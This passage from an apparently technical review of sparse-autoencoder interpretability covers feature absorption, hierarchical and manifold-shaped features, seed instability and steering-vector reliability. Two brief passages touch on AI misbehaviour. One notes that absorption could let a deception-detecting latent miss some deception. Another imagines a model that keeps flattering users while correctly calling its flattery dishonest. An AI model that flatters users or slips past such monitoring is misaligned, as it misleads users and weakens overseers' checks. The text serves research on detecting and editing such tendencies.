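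The sparsity penalty explains why. Let $p$ be the direction for the broad feature, the parent, and $c$ the direction for the narrow one, the child. Both have length one, and they are perpendicular. Whenever the child is present, so is the parent, and the activation is $p + c$. The autoencoder can rebuild it in two ways:

$$1\cdot p + 1\cdot c \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{p+c}{\sqrt{2}}$$

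When a parent concept and its child are both present, two separate latents can represent them, each with a value of 1, so the summed activation is 2. A single merged latent, whose vector must also have length one, can represent both with a value of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Training favours the merged latent because its activation is lower. The parent latent must then be zero whenever the child is present. A ReLU latent with the score $(p - c)\cdot x$ does this, because its score is 1 when only the parent is present and 0 when both are.

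Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder on four perpendicular features to check the explanation. When the features occurred independently, it recovered all four. When they made one feature (the child) occur only together with another (the parent), the parent's latent stopped activating on inputs that contained both. The parent was present in 25 percent of inputs and the child in 5 percent. Separate latents would therefore have an average summed activation of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30, while using one merged latent for inputs with both features lowers it to 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27. This reduction depends on nesting, because if the child often occurred alone, the merged latent would wrongly add the parent to the reconstruction.

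Absorption turns nested sets into something closer to a partition, in which "starts with S, except 'short'" and "short" do not overlap. The nesting disappears from the lists of active latents, but the merged vector, $p + c$, still contains the parent's direction, much as Park and colleagues' vector for "mammal" contains the one for "animal". Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model autoencoders they tested, and changing the size or sparsity did not remove it. A latent for deception could have similar gaps, so anyone using it to check a model could miss some deception.

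Training also favors merging parent and child in autoencoders that have no sparsity penalty but keep only the $k$ largest latents. Merging frees one of the $k$ places for another latent that can improve the reconstruction.

### Autoencoders with a built-in hierarchy

The best-known remedy is the Matryoshka autoencoder, whose latents form a series of nested groups. The first group has to reconstruct the activation by itself, then the first and second together, and so on up to the full list. Suppose the first group contains a latent for the parent but none for the child. If the parent latent is inactive on $p + c$, this group reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of 2. If the latent is active with a value of 1, the error falls to 1. Training therefore favors keeping the parent latent active on "short".

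Bolik and colleagues used Gemma autoencoders of this type and still lost many latents when they added adjectives. Other types showed broadly similar trends, so absorption is probably not the main cause of those losses.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the autoencoder more directly. Each latent below the top level has a parent and can be active only when that parent is. The autoencoder must also reconstruct the activation at every level, and during training it periodically gives new parents to latents that have stopped activating. In tests on GPT-2 small, tree-shaped and Matryoshka autoencoders had similar rates of splitting and absorption, and both did better than a standard autoencoder that keeps the $k$ largest latents.

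The tree guarantees that a child latent is active only on inputs where its parent is also active, but this is not enough to make the child a subcategory. In one tree, a latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" had a supposed child that responded to "Republican" and "Democrat". The parent was always active on these words, but only weakly. Another latent was active on a fifth of all tokens, so nearly any narrower latent could be counted as its child.

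Cao and colleagues therefore add a second condition. They train a probe to detect the inputs that activate the child, and let $d$ be the direction it finds. With $v_c$ and $v_p$ as the vectors of the child and parent latents, they score the pair by

$$\min\big(d \cdot v_c,\ d \cdot v_p\big)$$

The score is high only if both vectors point towards the child's concept. The politics latent scores poorly because the vector for time words contributes little to that direction. Tree-shaped autoencoders produced many more pairs that met both conditions than the alternatives did, though the comparison somewhat favours them because they are trained to meet those conditions. They also had more latents that never activated, and some of their pairs still failed the second condition.

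In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compared six kinds of autoencoder on activations from three image encoders. For most of the autoencoders, they used 500,000 images to infer parent-child relations from how often latents were active together, and another 500,000 to evaluate the result. In a good hierarchy, parents had to be more general than their children and active whenever their children were, among other requirements.

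Even in a standard autoencoder, about a third of the latents for the encoder CLIP fitted into a hierarchy, in which children resembled one another and were usually more specific than their parents. But most of the hierarchies had only two levels. The exception was a Matryoshka variant that nests the number of active latents instead of the list of latents. In its hierarchy, 1,147 of the 3,341 latents were at the third level or deeper.

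An autoencoder with a fixed hierarchy, similar to the tree, switched parent and child latents on together as intended. But the children were no more specific than their parents, and often less so, which shows that forcing latents to nest does not ensure that their meanings nest.

Grandien and colleagues also found a milder kind of absorption, which they call soft, where the parent latent stays active but weakens as the child feature grows stronger. This happens if the child latent's vector contains part of the parent's direction. Suppose this vector is $0.6p + 0.8c$ and the activation is $p + sc$, where $s$ is the strength of the child feature. The child latent must have a value of $1.25s$ to supply $sc$, and this also supplies $0.75s$ of the parent's direction. The parent latent adds only the remaining $1 - 0.75s$, so its value is 0.63 when $s$ is 0.5 and 0.25 when $s$ is 1, although the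 parent feature is equally present in both cases.

Matryoshka autoencoders reduced the cases in which a general latent failed to activate at all, but remained prone to soft absorption, in which it activates too weakly. This is a problem for treating a latent's strength as a degree of membership, because a robin could then score higher as a robin than as a bird, even if every input that activates the robin latent also activates the bird latent. Some such cases are reasonable if strength measures evidence instead, since a picture can clearly show an egg without making it clear that it came from a chicken.

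The study covers only images. It measures meaning using similarities computed by the encoders, so a good score does not guarantee a hierarchy that people would recognise. One otherwise sensible group of birds included angels, presumably because of their wings. Another latent had swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards as its children, because CLIP learned from captioned images and associated all three with the word "pool".

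## Are the units in the network or in the tool that finds them?

An autoencoder's design partly determines whether its latent for "starts with S" is active on "short", even when the underlying network is the same. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that every design of sparse autoencoder suits concepts with a particular shape in activation space and tends to miss the others.

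Their argument concerns the step that turns raw scores into latent values. An autoencoder first computes a list of scores $v = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}$, one for each latent. It then replaces that list with the nearest one in a permitted set $S$, an operation known as projection:

$$z = \underset{\pi \in S}{\arg\min}\ \lVert \pi - v \rVert^2$$

In a ReLU autoencoder, $S$ contains every list without negative numbers, so the scores (3, −1, 2) become (3, 0, 2). In a TopK autoencoder, which keeps only the $k$ largest latents, the lists in $S$ also have at most $k$ numbers above zero, so with $k = 1$ the same scores become (3, 0, 0). In a JumpReLU autoencoder, each latent has its own threshold and is zero below it. This amounts to combining ReLU with a second projection that switches latents on or off.

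The permitted set determines where in activation space a latent is active. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, so it suits concepts that such a boundary separates from all the others. A TopK latent is active when its score is among the $k$ highest. If we ignore the offsets, doubling an activation doubles every score and leaves the same $k$ latents active, so only the activation's direction determines which latents are active. TopK therefore suits concepts that lie at different angles. It also suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions, because every input gets $k$ latents regardless of how many directions its concept varies in.

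Hindupur and colleagues designed an alternative, SpaDE, in which every latent has a prototype in activation space. A latent's score is the squared distance from the activation to that prototype, multiplied by a negative constant. The permitted lists are those whose numbers are non-negative and add up to one. If the constant is −0.1 and the prototypes are again "bird" at (4,1) and "mammal" at (1,4), the penguin at (3,2) has scores of −0.2 and −0.8. The permitted list nearest to those scores is (0.8, 0.2). The bat gets (0.2, 0.8) and the robin (1, 0).

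These values only compare each prototype with the others, so they aren't degrees of membership, although they look like them. The point (7,4) gets (1, 0) even though it is far from both prototypes. SpaDE is therefore closer to a partition with softened boundaries than to the prototype model.

### What each design misses

To test the argument, Hindupur and colleagues trained all four designs on artificial data that broke one assumption at a time. One dataset had clusters of points in a plane. Some clusters were far from the origin and easy to separate from the rest with a straight line, while others were closer in and surrounded by other clusters. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents matched an outlying cluster perfectly (F1 of 1) but never exceeded 0.5 on a surrounded one. TopK did rather poorly on both. SpaDE reached 1 on both, though it sometimes split a cluster in two.

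Another dataset had five clusters with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK used the same number of latents for every cluster, and it explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. The other designs used more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

SpaDE also did best on activations from trained networks. In small transformers trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, some of SpaDE's latents matched parts of speech perfectly. On DINOv2 activations for image patches from ten classes of photographs, it had the best-matching latents for every class.

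However, the concepts in all these tests were mutually exclusive, as in a partition, which favours a design whose latents share a fixed total. A flat boundary can also exist even when a ReLU latent scores low, as Zhang and colleagues showed with a near-perfect linear classifier.

SpaDE performs poorly on ordinary text, where many concepts occur together. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that it explained about 62 percent of the variance in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, while the other designs explained at least 84 percent. They also prove that if an activation is the sum of two concepts in perpendicular directions, prototypes that cover the activations well can't lie close to either concept alone. A prototype has to represent a combination, such as a polite sentence about Monday, whereas the other designs can add a vector for politeness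 to one for Monday.

### Circles, spirals and curved surfaces

Some concepts have values that run in a cycle or along a scale, and none of these designs has a unit of that shape. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped the latents of autoencoders whose vectors pointed in similar directions and looked at the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, one group contained the days of the week, arranged in order around a circle. Others did the same for months and for the years of the twentieth century. If Monday is day 0, day $d$ lies at

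$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi d}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi d}{7}\right)$$

so moving two days ahead is a rotation by two-sevenths of a turn.

A circle needs two dimensions, but so do two unrelated features. Engels and colleagues therefore count a multi-dimensional feature as genuine only if it can't be split into independent parts, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that never occur together, such as dog breeds. A unit circle qualifies because when the first coordinate is 1, the second must be 0.

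Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circle. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers then moved the activation for the day to another point on the circle and set everything outside the circle to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has a circle but got only 8 of the 49 right, so having one isn't enough for the task. The researchers found few other shapes they could interpret, and were unsure whether their method had missed some or there were few to find.

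Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three medium-sized models represent numbers on a spiral. They traced the computation and found that the models add two numbers by combining their positions on the spiral to get the position of the sum. Lee and colleagues also list a spiral for the periodic table in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) report that colours form a cycle of hues in one of OpenAI's text-embedding models, and that twentieth-century years lie on a roughly logarithmic scale in GPT-2, with recent years farther apart. When Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B about 900 colour codes, its activations lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around the bowl and lightness as the other dimension.

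### Seven points or a ring?

Researchers see such shapes by plotting a limited number of activations, and a smooth curve through seven points, one for each day of the week, doesn't prove that the network uses the positions between them. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that it does. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday on the circle, and "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Tuesday.

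Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated this test and found the same shifts, but they were small. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. The shifts also had almost no effect on the model's predictions. When the researchers moved a day up to halfway towards its neighbour, the hour that Llama-3.1-8B predicted for a train changed by about a minute at most. An equally large move in a direction off the ring changed the prediction by one to two hours.

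When a prompt was uncertain between two days, such as "Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation stayed on the spoke of one day or the other and moved 21 to 27 percent closer to the centre. Uncertainty therefore did not fill the gaps between the spokes. The distance from the centre seems to reflect confidence, and the angle gives the day.

Gupta and colleagues then moved activations around the ring in an early layer. The model's later activations and predictions changed slowly near each day and quickly between days, much like the jumps between stable regions that Janiak and colleagues had found. Moving activations around the ring in a late layer produced a smooth change, but this is weak evidence for a continuous ring because little computation remains to sharpen the differences. The stepwise pattern in the early-layer experiment arises partly because the model's vocabulary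 has a separate word for each day, although some of the pattern remained when the researchers excluded those words.

A partition into seven cells describes the angle fairly well for weekdays, as long as we add that the cells have a circular order. This result may not carry over to hue, because there are many shades between red and orange but no days between Monday and Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues did not test colours.

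### One shape, many latents

Bhalla and colleagues ask what happens when an autoencoder, whose latents each have a single direction, meets a curved shape. They model an activation as a sum of points, one from each of a few manifolds (smooth shapes of few dimensions):

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i)$$

Here $S$ is the small set of manifolds in use for this input, $m_i$ is a point on manifold $i$, and $f_i$ places that point in activation space. One manifold might be the circle of days and another the scale of temperatures. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, the sum reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. The Minkowski Representation Hypothesis uses a similar sum over flat-sided convex shapes.

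Suppose the circle of days has radius 1 and centre (2,2). Monday is at (3,2), Tuesday at about (2.62, 2.78) and Wednesday at about (1.78, 2.97). An autoencoder can represent the circle in several ways.

Bhalla and colleagues use "capture" to mean that a small, fixed group of latents spans the whole shape. Two latents along the axes would be enough, with values of 3 and 2 on Monday, 2.62 and 2.78 on Tuesday, and so on. Both are active every day, and neither has a meaning without the other.

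In tiling, each latent covers only part of the shape. The cleanest form is shattering, where seven latents cover the seven days and only one is active at a time. In dilution, the latents overlap. For example, fourteen latents might each be active on two or three neighbouring days, so that about five are active on any given day.

Representing Monday with the two axis latents adds 3 + 2 = 5 to the sparsity penalty, but representing it with a single latent whose vector points at Monday adds only 3.6. An autoencoder that follows its training objective may therefore shatter the circle, learning a separate latent for each day instead of the two axis latents.

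To see which of these happens, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, spirals and Möbius strips. Each 128-dimensional activation was the sum of points from four shapes. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents and different values of $k$. Small groups of latents reconstructed the shapes best when $k$ was near 4. At lower values the shapes were split across unrelated groups, and at higher values they were diluted. An autoencoder that captured all four shapes should need more than four active latents, because four of these shapes have about ten dimensions between them. The best value may therefore reflect a compromise rather than clean capture of all four.

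Five autoencoder designs trained on Llama-3.1-8B all diluted the model's shapes, including those for days, temperatures and colours. Reconstruction of these shapes kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions. In the sequence of years, some latents were active for years with the same last digit, and others covered a decade. Someone who read only the description of one last-digit latent might conclude that the model had a concept of "years ending in 7" and never notice the sequence it belongs to.

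### Putting the pieces back together

A natural way to regroup the latents is to look for vectors that point in similar directions, as Engels and colleagues did. This can fail even in the simplest case, because the two axis latents that capture the circle are perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues look instead at which latents are active together. They set $s_i$ to 1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if it is not, and fit the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. In this model, the states of the other latents determine the odds that latent $i$ is active:

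$$\ln\frac{P(s_i = 1)}{P(s_i = -1)} = 2h_i + 2\sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij}\, s_j$$

The number $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between latents $i$ and $j$ after accounting for all the others. It is positive if one makes the other more likely to be active and negative if they exclude each other. A captured shape gives mostly positive couplings, a shattered one mostly negative, and a diluted one a mixture. Latents with strong couplings of either sign go into the same group.

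The couplings correctly grouped three latents each for days, colours and temperature, while similarity of direction did not. A simpler measure, how often one latent is active when another is, worked about as well. When applied to a whole autoencoder without labels, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and one nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues regard the method as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the couplings.

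Strong couplings show that latents belong together, but not that they tile a continuous shape. Latents for the mutually exclusive values of any variable would also have negative couplings. Latents for the 28 professions in Naowarat and colleagues' biographies would exclude one another just as latents for neighbouring hues do, even though professions don't shade into one another as hues do. To tell the two cases apart, researchers have to test what lies between the latents, as Gupta and colleagues did for weekdays.

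### Three pictures of one circle

Autoencoders can make the same circle of days of the week look like evidence for any of the three models. If an autoencoder shatters the circle, each input activates one latent, so the latents look like a partition. If it dilutes the circle, Tuesday activates both a latent for Monday to Wednesday and one for Tuesday to Thursday, so the latents look like overlapping sets. SpaDE would represent the circle with prototypes. We couldn't infer from any of these results how the network itself divides the circle, or whether it does.

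The dilution case is the biggest problem for the overlapping-sets model, because much of the evidence for that model comes from autoencoders. When several latents are active on one input, they may represent several concepts, like "bird" and "winged animal" for the robin, or they may be overlapping descriptions of one position on one curve. A count of active latents doesn't separate the two, which is another reason not to read a list of latents as a list of an item's properties.

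A circle is also a poor fit for a single prototype. The average of the seven days is the centre, which is not a day, and all seven are equally far from it. The circle is better compared with one of Gärdenfors's domains, such as colour, than with a category. The three models disagree about whether the regions within a domain, such as "red", have sharp edges, overlap, or fade from a centre. Finding the domain doesn't settle which model is right, but it does mean that researchers should measure closeness to red along the curve, not straight across the middle.

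### How far autoencoders agree

If the latents correspond to units in the network, autoencoders trained separately on the same network should find the same ones. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines an autoencoder as identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data are guaranteed to give approximately the same vectors and latent values, apart from trivial differences such as their order.

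Current sparse autoencoders do not reliably find the same units in the same network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They matched each latent with a partner in the other autoencoder and counted it as shared if the two encoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and the two decoder vectors did too. On a small model, Pythia 160M, the autoencoders shared 42 percent of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with 131,000 latents shared 30 percent.

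Many of the unshared latents were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while the closest latent in the other autoencoder responded to short fragments inside longer words. Among nine autoencoders trained on the small model, about 35 percent of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Agreement fell as the autoencoders grew.

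In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a less discouraging result from 96 TopK autoencoders trained on GPT-2. A typical latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. Their test was easier to pass because they compared only decoder vectors and used smaller autoencoders. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95 percent of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 percent. The table compares three designs with about 60 active latents per token.

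| Design | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 89% | 52% | 10% |

The more stable designs reconstructed the activations less well. More training reduced the share of unstable latents in the TopK autoencoders, but the share levelled off at about 8 percent.

Autoencoders of different sizes also find different units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved latents from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some latents improved the reconstruction, so the smaller autoencoder had missed something. Of the 1,536 latents in one autoencoder, 657, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in an autoencoder half its size. Other latents made the reconstruction worse until the researchers removed similar ones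 from the smaller autoencoder, because the two sets described the same information.

A larger autoencoder can replace the units a smaller one finds, as well as add to them. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might have six latents, one for each colour and shape, so that a blue square activates "blue" and "square". A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, so that a blue square activates only "blue square". The six latents form overlapping sets and the nine form a partition, though the network is the same. To look for such combinations in GPT-2, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the vectors of the first. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Such parts accounted for only about 55 percent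 of the variance in the vectors.

### No true units, or several descriptions of one shape?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that there is no universal set of features for autoencoders to find. They regard the latents as a useful way to divide activation space into categories, which researchers can divide again as needed. Leask and colleagues conclude more cautiously that no size of autoencoder gives a unique and complete list of indivisible units, but they leave open whether some other method could.

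Bhalla and colleagues offer a different explanation, which Paulo and Belrose had already mentioned as a possibility. In this explanation, the network has a definite structure, but several sets of latents describe it equally well. For example, six latents could cover a circle of hues with their centres at red, yellow, green and so on, and six others, each shifted by half a step, would cover it equally well. The random seed determines which set an autoencoder learns, so two autoencoders can have no latents in common and still describe the same circle.

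Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect on artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which shared one plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 in nearly every run. Latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although different runs found much the same plane. Similarly, in GPT-2, the unstable latents from different runs fell in the same part of activation space.

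But that part had about 60 percent as many effective dimensions as the layer, far more than a circle or a spiral has. Many of the unstable latents responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, which aren't obvious candidates for a smooth shape either. The artificial data prove that a shared shape can cause disagreement between seeds, but not that it causes most of the disagreement in language models, and Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that it does.

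Bhalla and colleagues compared different autoencoder designs. The latents matched poorly across designs, but for activations from a single shape, such as the days, the designs described positions on it in much the same way. This is only weak support for the shared-shape explanation. Any autoencoder that reconstructs the activations well has to preserve the shapes in them, so agreement at that level is close to guaranteed.

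Hardly any latents were stable when Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, so stability in the trained model must reflect something the model learned. Removing the trained model's stable latents also damaged reconstruction and next-word prediction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The claim that there are no true units is therefore also too strong. Barez and colleagues add that broad groups of related latents may be more stable than single latents, and recommend that researchers report stability alongside reconstruction error.

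Still, a stable latent may not be a unit that the network uses. The sparsity penalty biases every run in the same way, so a hundred autoencoders could all learn "blue square" when the network represents "blue" and "square" separately, or all learn a "starts with S" latent that doesn't activate on "short". Agreement between seeds rules out errors caused by the starting weights, but not those caused by the training objective.

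Comparing weekdays with hues would be a good test of the two explanations. If different seeds produce different latents because several tilings fit one continuous shape, the centres of the hue latents should vary between seeds, but the weekday latents should stay the same because the weekday data form seven separate clusters. If the latents are only convenient ways of cutting up the space, there is less reason to expect every seed to produce the same weekday latents.

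## What each model implies for editing a learned value

A model can have an accurate concept of honesty without any tendency to be honest. It can use the concept to spot a lie in a witness statement or to write a swindler's lines in a play. Only the tendency counts as a learned value, and it shows in what the model does when a false answer would please the user.

Suppose a developer teaches a model that flattery is not honest. If the model favours whatever it classifies as honest, it will flatter less. But if it flatters because training rewarded flattery directly, it may keep flattering and, when asked, correctly call its own compliments dishonest. Training against compliments could stop the flattery while the model still classifies flattery as honest.

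Steering experiments often blur the distinction between a trait as a topic and the tendency to show that trait. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, had a language model write texts that exhibited a trait and used the average activation over those texts to build a steering vector. Strong steering towards "evil" made words such as "horrifying" and "murderous" likely, and steering towards "lying" favoured "absurd", "thieves" and "truth", which are mostly words for talking about evil or lies. Steering towards sycophancy, however, favoured words a flatterer would use, such as "you", "brilliant" and "superior". A vector built this way probably mixes the topic with the tendency, because texts by an evil character also tend to be about evil things.

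A concept and a motive can also be connected inside the model. Sofroniew and colleagues derived emotion vectors from stories about emotions, yet adding these vectors changed which activities the model preferred. Editing a concept may therefore change a motive, but only a separate test of behaviour can show that it did.

### Changing the concept or moving the activation

In the partition model, editing a concept means moving a boundary. In the two-number example, an animal counts as a bird if its linear score, $6(x_1 - x_2)$, is above 0. Lowering that threshold to −7 classifies the bat at (2,3) as a bird, because its score is −6, but also every other mammal that scores between −7 and 0. In the overlapping-sets model, the editor changes a single membership without changing the others.

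In the prototype model, the editor moves the prototype. Shifting the bird prototype from (4,1) to (3,2) reduces the bat's squared distance from 8 to 2. It also raises the robin's from 0 to 2, which unintentionally makes the robin a worse example of a bird.

All of these edits change how the network treats every input, so they normally require changing its weights. Steering leaves the concept alone and moves the activation. Besides adding a multiple of a fixed vector, an editor can move the activation part of the way to a chosen point $p$:

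$$x \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha p$$

The difference between the bird and mammal prototypes is (3,−3). The table shows what happens to the bat under each method.

| Edit to the bat | New position | Linear score | Squared distance from the bird prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2,3) | −6 | 8 |
| Add (3,−3) once | (5,0) | 30 | 2 |
| Add (3,−3) twice | (8,−3) | 66 | 32 |
| Move halfway to the prototype | (3,2) | 6 | 2 |
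| Move all the way to the prototype | (4,1) | 18 | 0 |

In a partition, the bat's label changes to "bird" once one-sixth of the vector has been added, and then stays the same. A graded linear feature keeps growing as more of the vector is added. In the prototype model, the bat is the best possible bird at two-thirds of the vector, and at twice the vector it is a worse bird than before the edit.

Addition takes the bat to the prototype only because the bat lies on the line through both prototypes. The closest it can bring an animal at (2,5) is (5,2), which is still a squared distance of 2 from the prototype. Moving towards the prototype works from any starting point, but at full strength every animal ends up at the same point and loses whatever else its activation encoded.

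### What happens as steering gets stronger

Taimeskhanov and colleagues studied the effect of steering strength in theory and in eleven language models. Their theory partitions tokens into concepts and assumes that the steering vector is the difference between two averages. It predicts that, as strength increases, the total probability of the target concept's words rises along an S-shaped curve and levels off, while the probabilities of most individual words rise, peak and then decline.

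To see how both can happen, suppose "happy" starts with a score of 0, "ecstatic" with a score of −3, and all other words with a combined score of 2. Each unit of steering towards joy adds 1 to the score of "happy" and 2 to the score of "ecstatic", and leaves the combined score of the other words unchanged. The model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

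| Strength | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 1% | 12% |
| 2 | 42% | 16% | 58% |
| 4 | 26% | 71% | 96% |

As steering gets stronger, the probability of the word "happy" rises and then falls because "ecstatic" overtakes it. This happens without a prototype, so a peak in a single word or phrase isn't evidence that steering has passed the centre of a concept.

To test the prediction about whole concepts, the researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and used another model to judge whether the concept was present. The concept's frequency mostly rose and levelled off as predicted, though punctuation sometimes took over the output. This fits crisp membership better than closeness to a centre, which should decline once the activation passes the centre. But the judge gave only yes-or-no answers, so the test could not have detected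 a concept that was still present but becoming less typical.

Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. For small strengths the theory gives the increase in loss as

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE}(\alpha) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,V\alpha^2$$

where $V$ measures how unevenly the steering vector affects the words the model might produce. Doubling a small strength therefore roughly quadruples the damage. At very high strengths the damage levels off, because the network rescales its activations and the steering vector drowns out the prompt. The output then depends on the vector alone.

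Under Fel and colleagues' archetype hypothesis, concepts are points, so steering should instead have its greatest effect when the activation reaches the archetype, and going further should push the activation away from real data. They suggest that this could explain why steering stops helping, or backfires, at high strengths. But the linear theory also predicts a plateau and a growing loss, so these failures don't favour the archetype hypothesis over it.

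### Steering towards centres and along curves

Shafran and colleagues compared the two methods more directly. They moved activations towards the centres of their regions, and for the other methods they added vectors. They gave the models the opening "I think that", tried 15 strengths, and had GPT-4o-mini rate eight completions at each strength for fluency and match to the concept. In Gemma-2-2B, the median score for steering towards centres was roughly double that for sparse autoencoders. In Llama-3.1-8B it was about a third higher, except at one layer. Steering towards centres also scored higher than using differences between averages in most settings.

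This is moderate evidence for treating a concept as a location. The comparison scored each method at its best steering strength, so it doesn't show whether overshooting a centre weakens the concept. The methods also steered towards different concepts, each with its own description, and poor descriptions would have lowered the autoencoders' scores. Both a plain prompt and ReFT-r1, which learns directions from labelled examples, scored higher than the centres.

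If a concept's values lie along a curve, a straight line between two of them leaves the region of ordinary activations. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, steered Llama 3.1 8B along curves instead. They averaged the activations for each weekday, month, letter or age and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted another curve to the model's normal output probabilities, so that they could measure how far steering pushed the outputs from normal. For two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$, their distance is

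$$d(p,q) = -\ln \sum_i \sqrt{p_i\, q_i}$$

The distance is 0 when the two outputs are identical. It is 0.35 if the steered model splits its probability evenly between Monday and Friday while the closest normal output puts all of its probability on Monday.

Over all four tasks, curved steering was about 2.8 times closer to normal than straight-line steering. Added up along the whole path, the distance from normal for weekdays was 0.34 with curves and 0.93 with straight lines. For ages, it was 5.21 with curves and 13.49 with straight lines. From one weekday to another, curved steering moved probability through the days in between, while straight-line steering often jumped between non-adjacent days.

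Part of this result follows from the design, because the curve passes through the averages for the intermediate days. The researchers also worked in the other direction, searching for activations that would make the outputs follow their normal curve. The resulting paths resembled the activation curve more than a straight line did, which is better evidence that the curve matters to the model's computation. However, they intervened at layer 28 of 32, and Gupta and colleagues found for weekdays that a smooth response there is little evidence of how earlier layers divide the circle.

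Other studies also find that steering in a straight line can distort a model's output. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a model whose predictions form a bell curve over numbers. Steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 made the curve much too wide at 500, while a path through intermediate averages preserved the curve's shape. *Curveball Steering* (2026) reports that curved steering helped most where activation space was strongly curved, in models of up to 4 billion parameters, though it needed more data and computation.

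These results support prototypes only loosely, because the curves pass through many centres. They also concern quantities with an obvious order. None of these studies mapped the points between honesty and deceit, which a developer would need to steer along a curve from one to the other.

### Why steering vectors fail

Many steering vectors work on average but shift the model's behaviour the wrong way on some inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) investigates the cause using Llama 2 7B and 36 datasets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. The vectors came from contrastive activation addition (CAA), which averages the differences between activations for answers that show a behaviour and answers that don't.

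Steering was more reliable when those differences pointed in similar directions and when the two groups of activations were well separated along the resulting vector. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) also predicts that separation matters, and cites earlier evidence that the dataset explains steerability better than the choice of model does.

CAA produces no vector for the category of flying animals, because the flightless penguin lies halfway between the robin and the bat. The robin minus the penguin is (1,−1) and the bat minus the penguin is (−1,1), so the average difference is zero, even though moving the penguin in either direction could make it a flier. Fairness could have the same problem if equal treatment and treatment according to need lay on opposite sides of unfair treatment. A model with several prototypes would let the editor choose one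 of them.

Braun also found that different wordings of the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. This may be because the vectors differ mainly in dimensions that don't affect the behaviour. If the layer had a third number that didn't affect the bird score, adding (3,−3,5) would change the score as much as adding (3,−3,0), although the cosine between the two vectors is only 0.65.

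Steering along dimensions that later layers respond to can do harm. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) measured how abruptly behaviour responds to small changes in a steering vector. Steering along the most sensitive, or "sharp", directions reversed the intended behaviour in 53 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the condition. Removing the sharp part barely changed a typical vector (its cosine with the original stayed above 0.974) but made its effect much less erratic. None of the three models in its plain form predicts this sensitivity, because they describe where a concept is and not how the rest of the network responds to an edit.

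### A latent's label and its effect

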